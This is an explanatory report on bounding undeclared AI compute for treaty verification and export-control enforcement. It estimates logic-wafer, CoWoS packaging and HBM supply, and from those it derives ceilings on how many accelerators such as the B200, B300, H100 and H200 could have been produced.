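# Bounding Undeclared AI Compute from Chip, Wafer and Memory Supply

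## What undeclared compute is and why analysts count chips

Undeclared compute is AI computing power whose owner and location nobody has reported to the verifier. It comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that developers buy by the thousand to train and run models (running a trained model is called inference). The verifier wants to know how many accelerators a state or company could hold beyond those it reports. Very few factories can make these chips or their main parts, so an analyst can estimate how many chips the available parts would allow, then subtract those whose locations are known.

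The problem arises under any agreement to limit AI development. If the United States and China agreed to cap the size of training runs, each would have to check how the other uses its declared chips and also rule out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. Its category of undeclared uses includes unreported work inside known data centres, as well as hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Counting chips helps only with the hidden sites and scattered collections. The paper's main verification methods rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. It treats open-source information, which would presumably include outside estimates of chip supply, as a less robust supplement.

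Export controls raise the same question without a treaty. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and officials want to know how many are there despite the restrictions. In this case, chips sold under license are the equivalent of declared chips. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) estimated that a 2026 US rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make domestically that year. Chinese customers can also rent chips abroad through the cloud, which US rules generally allow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, excludes these from its work on smuggling and counts only chips physically moved into China.

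### The parts of an accelerator

The logic die, a piece of silicon cut from a processed wafer, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die hold the model's data and deliver it to the die at high speed. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with short, dense wiring that connects them. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the leading accelerators but do not manufacture them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes their logic wafers and also joins the logic to the memory in a process called CoWoS. Three companies make the HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

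Nvidia's H100 and H200 show why an analyst has to count logic dies and HBM stacks separately. IFP notes that both chips contain the same logic die, but the H100 has five HBM stacks and the H200 has six. A manufacturer with 1,000 working dies and 5,000 stacks could build 1,000 H100s but only 833 H200s, because memory would be the binding input and 167 dies would go unused.

Epoch AI identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. Logic wafers limited production less, because the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge supply and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had a different supply chain that drew on imported dies and memory, so this report covers it separately later.

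### Adding up unlike chips

Analysts usually add up old and new accelerators in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The unit leaves out memory, which is a serious omission for inference. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model has to read its parameters from memory, and the chip's arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for them. The H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under US export limits for China, has weak arithmetic and fast memory. The H100 and H200 figures below come from the reference tables in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, and the H20 figures come from Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis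 of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs*. The last column shows the time to read 70 GB of parameters once, calculated by dividing 70 GB by the memory bandwidth.

| Chip | H100e rating | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 21 ms |
| H200 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15 ms |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 18 ms |

The H20 is rated at about 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e), which is its 296 trillion operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. A hundred thousand H20s therefore count as 15,000 H100e. Yet SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, judged the H20 over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference, and ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* repeats the 20 percent figure for peak tokens per second. Most of that advantage probably comes from the H20's memory bandwidth, which is 1.19 times the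 H100's. For such work, the H100e rating undervalues the H20 about eightfold. The gap should narrow when an operator serves many users in large batches, which depends more on arithmetic speed, and the low rating is closer to fair for training.

Rated specifications can also overstate a chip's performance. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2025, worth 460,000 H100e, or 0.77 each. But CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, which would make the same chips worth 360,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* ranks Huawei above Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power over the past year, but cautions that rated speed may not match real performance. If H100e undervalues H20s and overvalues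 Ascends, that ranking could be different for inference.

*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues more broadly that chip designs have diverged so far that one "operation" no longer means the same thing on every chip. Epoch AI has since built an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. On its *AI chips* page, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A checker does best to count chips by model and convert the totals at the end, using a unit suited to the activity of concern.

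### The accounting identity

The ledger itself is simple. In words, undeclared chips equal the opening stock plus production, minus declared chips, minus chips that have been retired or destroyed:

U = S + P − D − R

S is every accelerator in existence when the count begins, P is what factories have made since, D is what owners have declared, and R is what has worn out or gone to scrap. For a single country, chips also cross the border:

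U = S + P + I − X − D − R

Here I is imports and X is exports, and both must include unrecorded shipments. Imports and exports cancel when summed over all countries, so smuggling a chip from one country to another doesn't change the world total. But a national count that uses only customs records will miss every chip smuggled into the country.

In a hypothetical example of the identity, a country starts with 300,000 H100e, makes an estimated 500,000, imports 200,000, exports none, retires 50,000 and declares 850,000, which leaves a remainder of 100,000. If the country actually made 450,000, 10 percent less than estimated, the remainder falls to 50,000. If it made 400,000, 20 percent less, the remainder is zero. The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, and all of their errors carry over to it, which is the main reason analysts spend so much effort on estimating production.

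A production count also has to include chips that a manufacturer has built but not yet sold, which sales records leave out. That stock can be large. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI accounts for this figure when it estimates how many parts the company used. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so this stockpile alone held more computing power than all the chips Huawei made that year.

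Retirements are less certain. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that the stock is growing so fast that old chips hardly matter. Setting R to zero raises the remainder, which is safe when estimating an upper limit but could overstate the case for an accusation. An owner hiding compute has an incentive to report working chips as scrap, which would lower the remainder.

### Ceilings, estimates and intervals

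Analysts publish three kinds of number about chip production, and readers often treat them as interchangeable.

A production ceiling is the largest number of accelerators that given inputs could yield under stated assumptions. A best estimate is the number that was probably made, and it should normally be lower than the ceiling because factories lose output to idle time and some parts go to other products. The 90% interval reported with the estimate is the range that the estimator believes has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value. In its components dataset, Epoch AI runs 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles. The upper end of such an interval is not a ceiling, because the true value has a 5 percent chance of exceeding it even if the model is right, and the interval doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

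You et al. estimate Huawei's total 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That 170,000 H100e range is narrow enough for a government asking whether Huawei is catching up with Nvidia, but the estimate on its own is too imprecise for an inspector looking for a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows how a supposed upper limit can be too low. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley projected 1.1 to 1.4 million units for the year, based on the CoWoS capacity TSMC had allocated to the chip. You and colleagues used this projection as one of several upper limits but noted that it already looked too low. Their own figure for 2025 is about 2 million. Allocations reflect expectations, and a customer can later get more capacity. A true upper limit would have to assume that the chip received all the capacity it conceivably could have, which would make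 the limit safer but much less informative.

The gap between ceiling and estimate narrows when factories run at full capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and in such a market few of the scarcest parts should go unused.

### Chips rather than buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, even though data centres are large, hot and visible from space. They have in mind a well-funded state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

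Their main worry is that such a state would spread its chips over many sites instead of building one large one. It could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and link them for a single training run. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Power use also becomes a weaker signal over time. Chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so after three years the same computing power would need about a quarter of the electricity. The worry depends largely on whether training works well across distant sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will, at a cost a government would tolerate, but they base this on what they call a cursory understanding of the research.

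Buildings are also a poor guide to where AI compute is. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since, but inspectors who demanded entry to every medium-sized data centre would still visit many sites with no accelerators, including some that run classified government networks. New AI chips, by contrast, are fabricated in fewer than 20 plants, and inspectors could track them from there.

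Lists of known buildings also give only a lower bound on total compute. When Federal Reserve (2026) staff charted computing clusters by country, they treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and the infrastructure opaque. Such a list cannot show that it is complete, but a supply-side upper bound limits how much compute it could be missing.

Scher and Thiergart recommend searching for buildings as well as counting chips. They think the search may work for sites of more than 50,000 chips.

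Their case is weakest for chips that had already left the factory when they wrote, because tracking that starts at the factory misses them. There were millions of these chips, and to their knowledge nobody had tracked them centrally. By January 2026 the world total had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A covert cluster of 100,000 H100s would be 0.7 percent of that.

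Untracked chips become a smaller share of total computing power as new chips are sold. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held after tracking began, the untracked chips would make up about 40 percent of total computing power after one year and 16 percent after two, even if none wore out. But the old chips would still exist, and an agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the decline in their share. Better algorithms make the old chips more useful. At the rate of progress that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and Thiergart hope that self-reporting, new laws and the small number of chip producers would help to locate a significant fraction of the existing chips.

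## Estimating the supply of wafers, packaging and memory

No public source gives the number of wafers, packaging slots or memory stacks that went into AI chips, so analysts estimate them from company accounts and trade reports. Epoch AI uses a different method for each input, and its published series covers 2024 and 2025. For 2025, its figures imply a world supply of about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers, 645,000 CoWoS wafers and $35 billion of HBM. Products other than AI chips used most of the logic wafers and some of the CoWoS wafers and HBM.

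### Logic wafers

The leading accelerators use logic dies from TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm processes, which are successive generations of its manufacturing technology. Every quarter, TSMC discloses each process's share of its wafer revenue, but not the number of wafers sold. Epoch AI divides the revenue from a process by an estimated price per wafer to get TSMC's wafer count. It then divides that count by TSMC's share of world capacity to include competitors' wafers.

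TSMC's 5 nm wafers brought in $10.08 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's central assumptions are a price of $17,500 and a 90 percent share of world capacity:

$10.08 billion ÷ $17,500 = 576,000 TSMC wafers

576,000 ÷ 0.90 = 640,000 wafers worldwide

The same steps for 3 nm, at $20,000 a wafer, give 400,000 TSMC wafers and 445,000 worldwide.

Only the revenue figure comes from TSMC. The price and the capacity share are analysts' judgements, which Epoch AI puts at $16,000 to $19,000 for a 5 nm wafer and 85 to 95 percent for the share. The lowest price and share give 741,000 wafers worldwide, 16 percent above the central figure, while the highest price and share give 558,000. A verifier who wants a production ceiling should start from 741,000. TSMC's 5 nm category also includes the 4 nm wafers that Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI prices at $18,500. If every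 wafer had sold at that price, the estimate of TSMC's own output would fall by 5 percent, to 545,000.

TSMC's share of capacity is less certain than its narrow range suggests. Analysts often quote 90 percent, but Epoch AI warns that this may include older 7 nm lines. Using a capacity share to estimate output also assumes that competitors run their factories as full as TSMC does. If they don't, the estimate of world output is too high. That error has probably shrunk, because EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports a notable increase in Samsung's orders for 4 nm and 5 nm class chips.

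Output is growing so fast that estimates also depend on the months they cover. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of world supply, 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, is below 3.8 million because it covers roughly September 2024 to August 2025, when factories would have made the dies for chips shipped in 2025. It counts one third of 2024's production and two thirds of 2025's. Applying the same weights to the newer quarterly figures gives 3.4 million, which is within the earlier range.

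Epoch AI checks its counts of TSMC's 3 nm shipments against a separate estimate by SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's counts are higher in every quarter of 2025. The last column of the table divides TSMC's revenue by the SemiAnalysis count to give the average price that count implies.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI count | SemiAnalysis count | Epoch AI higher by | Price implied by SemiAnalysis |
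|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87B | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Q2 | $6.03B | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64B | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01B | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI thinks the gap could come from its assumption of a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. The real average changes from quarter to quarter as customers switch between versions of the 3 nm process, and large or early customers may pay different prices. If the average was above $20,000, Epoch AI counted too many wafers. This explanation is plausible, but in two of the four quarters the price would have to be slightly above $22,000, the top of Epoch AI's own range, to close the gap. Either that range is a little low or SemiAnalysis undercounts.

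Revenue can also miss wafers that already exist. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how TSMC stores nearly finished wafers for customers in a "die bank" and books the revenue only when it completes and delivers them. In 2023 Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before the packaging lines could take them, and these were to wait in the die bank. A count based on revenue would have left them out until later, and a large enough bank could supply more chip production than one would estimate from recent revenue. For a ceiling, this error is more dangerous than assuming too low a price, because it makes the count too small.

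Even a good count of advanced wafers only loosely bounds the number of AI chips. The four big designers used so few of the world's advanced wafers in 2025 that a 10 percent error in the world total is about as large as their whole share. Packaging and memory give much tighter bounds because AI chips use most of the supply.

### Wafer prices in 2026

Assuming a fixed wafer price became harder to justify in 2026. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised wafer prices by more than 5 percent. In May, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese press report that 3 nm prices would rise by up to 15 percent in the second half of the year.

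The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) reports that TSMC's total revenue was $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that 3 nm made up 33 percent of wafer revenue and 5 nm 28 percent. Wafer revenue is smaller than total revenue because TSMC also sells packaging and other services. Epoch AI's figures imply wafer revenue of $28.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is about 85 percent of that quarter's total revenue, which was roughly $33.7 billion according to the growth forecast in Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

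If that proportion still held in the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm wafers brought in about $13.1 billion. At Epoch AI's price of $20,000 each, TSMC would have sold 654,000 of them. But Zeng gives TSMC's raised target for 3 nm capacity as 165,000 wafers a month, or 495,000 a quarter. Raising the price by the full 15 percent, to $23,000, lowers the count to 569,000, which is still above that target. TSMC may have built more capacity than it planned, wafers may now be a smaller part of its revenue, or the average price could be well above $23,000. Whatever combination of these explains the gap, an analyst who used the 2025 price for 2026 would probably count far too many 3 nm wafers.

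TSMC's total shipments also support this. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) puts them at 4.476 million wafers of all kinds, about 10 percent more than in the previous quarter, while TSMC's dollar revenue grew by 16 percent. Revenue per wafer therefore rose by roughly 5 percent. Some of that increase came from newer and more expensive processes taking a larger share of sales, but we can't tell how much from the total.

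The 2026 figures pose two smaller problems. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* reports the same percentages as shares of total sales, and an analyst who took that literally would count 18 percent too many wafers. TSMC's newer 2 nm process grew from 3 to 8 percent of revenue in one quarter. Epoch AI leaves 2 nm out because the accelerators it tracks use 3 nm or 5 nm dies, but the method will need a 2 nm price once AI chips move to that process.

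### CoWoS packaging

TSMC gives growth rates for its CoWoS capacity but doesn't publish the capacity in wafers per month. According to World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝*, the company told a technology forum that capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. UDN's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026) reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of packaging, said in August 2026 that capacity had almost doubled each year for three years. Figures for monthly capacity come from market researchers, banks and the trade press, who often rely on equipment makers and other suppliers.

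Epoch AI collects these reports for the end of each year and draws a straight line between them. The reports give 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints, 37,500 and 70,000, average capacity during 2025 was 53,750 wafers a month:

53,750 × 12 = 645,000 wafers in 2025

The low ends of both ranges give 600,000 and the high ends 690,000. Multiplying the year-end monthly figure by 12 would give 840,000, which overstates the total by 30 percent. The estimate of 645,000 assumes that capacity grew in a straight line, which is a guess. If most of the new packaging lines opened late in the year, the true total was lower.

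Epoch AI can check this figure against its separate estimate, based on chip sales, of how many CoWoS wafers the four designers used. For 2025 as a whole, estimated use was about 87 percent of estimated capacity, and demand exceeded supply in almost none of the simulations. The fit is worse for the first quarter of 2025, when estimated use reached 99 percent of capacity and, in many simulations, exceeded what TSMC could have packaged. The timing, the demand or the capacity must be wrong in those simulations. Epoch AI advises relying on the annual total where a single quarter looks surprising.

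Other analysts' estimates of demand are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and AMD's at 52,000 in 2025, against 55,000. The largest gap is for Google's chips, which JP Morgan put at 70,000 wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, against Epoch AI's 51,000 and 81,000. JP Morgan's figures cover all the wafers packaged for Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, so they may include chips for other customers. The agreement is reassuring, but these analysts probably get information from many of the same suppliers and could share the same mistakes.

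Capacity is also an upper limit on output. From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers used 83 to 86 percent of it. Other customers used some of the rest, and some probably stood idle. CoWoS also comes in several versions that can't always replace each other. In mid-2025, unused stock of the older version, CoWoS-S, was building up while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia needs for Blackwell, remained scarce. A ceiling that treats all CoWoS wafers as interchangeable will therefore be somewhat too high.

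### Forecasts of CoWoS capacity

Published figures for 2026 vary much more than those for 2025. In its dataset, Epoch AI assumes 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. The table compares that range with figures from Zeng and from two Taiwanese research firms, DIGITIMES and TrendForce (2026). TrendForce's figures are investors' estimates relayed from the local press. The table also includes a forecast by the Japanese bank Mizuho, from TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026), and figures reported in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

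| Published | Source | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 at end of 2026 |
| March 2026 | Zeng | 125,000 (target) |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Mizuho, in TechNews | 140,000 in 2026, raised from 120,000 |
| September 2026 | TecnoAndroid | 130,000 at end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | Tom's Hardware | more than 106,000 in 2026 |

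The newest figure, 106,000 wafers a month, is lower than the others from 2026, and Tom's Hardware doesn't specify whether it is the year's average or the year-end level. An average seems more likely, because capacity that rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000 would average 105,000, which fits both this figure and Mizuho's. Jun He's statement that capacity almost doubles each year also fits a year-end level of around 130,000. If 106,000 is the average, TSMC could package about 1.27 million wafers in 2026. If it is the year-end level, the total is about 1.06 million, and every chip ceiling based on it is a sixth lower.

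DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 when it expected growth in Nvidia's shipments to slow. A year later, the reported year-end level was almost 50 percent higher. The forecast would have been too low as an upper limit, as would Morgan Stanley's projection for Trainium2, so a ceiling for a future year should use the highest credible forecast.

Orders for packaging equipment should give some warning of the next increase, because Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Chen attributes the title's figure of 200,000 wafers a month to market chatter, and Tom's Hardware cites a 2027 target of 227,000.

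All these figures cover only TSMC, but other companies now do similar work. TrendForce's June report puts new capacity at outside packaging firms at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. That is hard to reconcile with a DIGITIMES forecast in UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, which puts 2027 demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor, two of the main outside firms, at 466,000 wafers. That is 5.5 times the 2026 level, which implies only about 85,000 wafers for all of 2026. New lines may open late or stand partly idle, but double counting could also explain some of the difference. World Journal reports that TSMC has begun to contract out more steps of the CoWoS process, so the same wafer could be counted in both TSMC's capacity and its contractor's.

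Intel offers another packaging method, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. TecnoAndroid cites estimates that the EMIB-T version could handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and more than twice that in 2028. DIGITIMES expects the world to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with 85.8 percent of them in TSMC packages. A ceiling based only on TSMC's capacity would leave out the other 3.7 million. That omission hardly mattered in 2025, but it will make the ceiling too low as more designers find alternatives to TSMC's packaging.

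### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI measures the HBM supply in dollars, because the public estimates of the whole market are in dollars. To get a quarterly figure, it divides one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's share of the market:

world HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

The suppliers disclose only part of what this requires. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in one quarter of its 2025 financial year and reached nearly $2 billion two quarters later. SK Hynix, the other main source for the estimate, reports HBM revenue as a percentage of its total revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. It put the figure at roughly 30 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm.

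Small errors in a supplier's market share can matter when estimating the size of the HBM market. If a supplier earned $2 billion from HBM and held 20 percent of the market, the world market would be $10 billion. If its true share was 18 percent, the market would be $11.1 billion, or 11 percent larger. For a supplier with half the market, the same two-point error would change the estimate by only 4 percent. This is a reason to use the largest supplier, SK Hynix, but its HBM revenue is itself estimated from rounded percentages, while Micron has sometimes disclosed its own more directly.

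The division is also partly circular. Counterpoint needs an estimate of the whole market to calculate a supplier's share, and dividing by that share largely recovers the estimate. Epoch AI therefore checks its quarterly figures against annual totals. Its four quarters add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion and $35 billion for the same years, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Since Epoch AI used these totals to both choose and check its quarterly estimates, the match doesn't show that each quarter is right. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual figures, which is reasonable, although they too depend on Micron's and Goldman Sachs's estimates of other companies' sales.

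Epoch AI's estimate of HBM supply is weakest for Samsung, because Epoch AI works mainly from SK Hynix and Micron figures and relies mostly on Counterpoint's market shares for Samsung's sales. Samsung supplied much of the HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024. If Counterpoint underestimated those sales, the estimated world total would be too low, and the uncounted memory would be among the most likely to end up in undeclared chips.

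A verifier who needs a physical quantity must also convert sales from dollars to gigabytes, which adds uncertainty. For HBM2e, an older generation, Epoch AI uses a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, so a billion dollars of sales is between 67 million and 83 million gigabytes. Newer generations have different prices, so the total also depends on how much of each generation the suppliers sold.

In 2026 memory prices rose far more than that. Wccftech's *TSMC Follows Samsung and SK Hynix Into Price Surge* (2026) describes the memory makers' increases as "meteoric". In October Samsung forecast that its third-quarter operating profit would be up more than 780 percent from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That forecast covers the whole company, so it can't be used to estimate HBM sales. But memory makers can't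 expand their factories anywhere near that fast, so most of the increase probably came from higher prices.

Suppose that HBM revenue doubled from $35 billion to $70 billion while the price per gigabyte rose by half. The supply of memory would have grown by only a third. An analyst who still used the 2025 price would conclude that supply had doubled, overstating it by 50 percent. A ceiling based on that estimate would still be safe, but it would allow for many chips that nobody could have made. Falling prices are worse for a verifier, because an analyst using the old price would underestimate the supply of memory, and real production could exceed the ceiling.

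The dollar figures are a more reliable measure of who bought the memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia bought 69 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, and TrendForce's figure is 68 percent. A price rise increases both Nvidia's spending and the total value of the market, so Nvidia's share stays about the same as long as other buyers face similar increases. CoWoS estimates count wafers, so the 20 percent price rise that TSMC is reportedly considering for CoWoS would not change them.

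## Calculating the maximum number of accelerators

An accelerator needs logic dies, space on an interposer and HBM stacks, so the supply of each limits how many accelerators can be made. The production ceiling is the lowest of these three limits. If the world had made only Nvidia's B200 accelerators in 2025, the estimated supplies would probably have been enough for about 7.2 million, and at most about 9.2 million. These figures leave out Huawei.

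### The formulas

chips from logic = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

chips from packaging = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

chips from memory = gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per chip

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because TSMC can't recover the dies and memory from a package that fails. A higher packaging yield raises all three limits by the same percentage, so it doesn't change which input sets the maximum. Die yield affects only the logic limit. The memory formula has no separate memory yield because the supply estimate counts HBM that suppliers have sold, which already excludes stacks that failed in the memory factory.

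Epoch AI publishes the reverse calculation, which starts from the number of chips and works out how many wafers and how much memory they used.

The number of dies per wafer can be estimated from the wafer's usable area and the area of each die. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm across with an area of about 67,900 square millimetres. A B200 contains two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Dividing the usable area by the area of one die gives 85 dies, but some of these would extend past the round edge. A standard approximation allows for them by subtracting π × 294 ÷ √(2 × 800), or about 23, which leaves 62 dies per wafer.

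The same approximation works, more roughly, for packages. A teardown described in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two large dies and eight HBM stacks in each package. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 mm for a stack, so the dies and stacks together cover 2,568 square millimetres, and 13 or 14 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer if there are no gaps between parts. De Vries-Gao (2025), in the *Joule* commentary *Artificial intelligence*, reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of 14. He used 7 to be cautious, because TSMC was having trouble with the new CoWoS-L process and nobody outside TSMC knew its yield.

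Later sales suggest that 7 working chips per wafer was too low. De Vries-Gao reports that Nvidia needed at most 43,000 CoWoS-L wafers in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 201,000 B200s in the last quarter of that year and 521,000 in the next quarter. Packaging happens roughly eight weeks before sale, so TSMC would have packaged about two thirds of the 521,000 before the end of 2024. On these figures, the 43,000 wafers produced about 550,000 working chips, or 13 per wafer. Both inputs are estimates, but they would have to be far off to bring the result down to 7.

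### The B200 and B300 in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the B200's die yield is 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60, and that its memory costs $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. It gives packaging yield as a range of 65 to 95 percent, and the calculation below uses the midpoint of 80. In *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, Epoch AI estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the $3,800 cost of dies and memory, which implies a packaging yield of 79 percent, close to the midpoint.

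The world made about 2.4 million 5 nm-class wafers in 2025, the type that the B200 uses. With 645,000 CoWoS wafers and $35 billion of HBM, the three limits are:

Logic: 2.4 million × 62 × 0.60 × 0.80 ÷ 2 = 35.7 million chips

Packaging: 645,000 × 14 × 0.80 = 7.2 million chips

Memory: ($35 billion ÷ $15) × 0.80 ÷ 192 = 9.7 million chips

Packaging sets the maximum number of B200s. There was enough memory for 35 percent more than could be packaged, and enough logic for almost five times as many. Even at the worst die yield, 40 percent, there was enough logic for 23.8 million. The uncertainty about wafer prices and die yields therefore does not affect the maximum, but a 10 percent error in CoWoS packaging capacity changes it by 10 percent.

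The B300 has the same H100e rating as the B200, about 2.5, but has 288 GB of memory instead of 192. If it also takes up the same space on a CoWoS wafer, the packaging limit is still 7.2 million, but the memory limit falls to 6.5 million, so memory sets the maximum. This assumes that B300 memory also costs $15 per gigabyte. At $17, the same $35 billion would have bought enough memory for only 5.7 million B300s.

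### How the ceiling depends on the chip

The table adds two older Nvidia chips, the H100 and H200, which have one logic die each. According to TechSearch International (2025), the H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. De Vries-Gao estimates that 29 H100s or H200s fit on a CoWoS wafer. Both chips are packaged with CoWoS-S, a mature process, and the table assumes a packaging yield of 97 percent, the middle of Epoch AI's range. The table prices all memory at $15 per gigabyte, although the H100 uses an older generation.

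| Chip | Logic limit | Packaging limit | Memory limit | Binding input | Ceiling in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 35.7M | 7.2M | 9.7M | Packaging | 18.3M |
| B300 | 35.7M | 7.2M | 6.5M | Memory | 16.4M |
| H200 | 84M | 18.1M | 16.1M | Memory | 16.1M |
| H100 | 84M | 18.1M | 28.3M | Packaging | 18.1M |

The number of chips varies almost threefold, but the total computing power varies by only 14 percent. A verifier who doesn't know which of these chips a factory made can therefore bound the factory's total computing power much more tightly than its number of chips. The totals are close partly by luck, because a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 and happens to use about 2.5 times as much packaging, counting failed packages.

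Whether packaging or memory limits production of a chip depends on how much HBM a full CoWoS wafer of that chip needs compared with the HBM available per wafer. In 2025 the world had about 3,600 GB of HBM for every CoWoS wafer. A wafer of B200s holds 14 chips with 192 GB each and needs about 2,700 GB, so some memory would be left over. A wafer of B300s needs about 4,000 GB and a wafer of H200s about 4,100 GB, so memory runs out first. Packaging yield cancels out of this comparison.

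When memory is scarce, the choice of chip matters more than it appears to in the table. Before packaging losses, a B200 provides about 1.9 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as an H200, and a B300 provides about 1.2 times as much as an H200. A state with a fixed stock of HBM and plenty of packaging capacity would therefore get far more rated computing power by making B200s, if it had the design and the logic dies.

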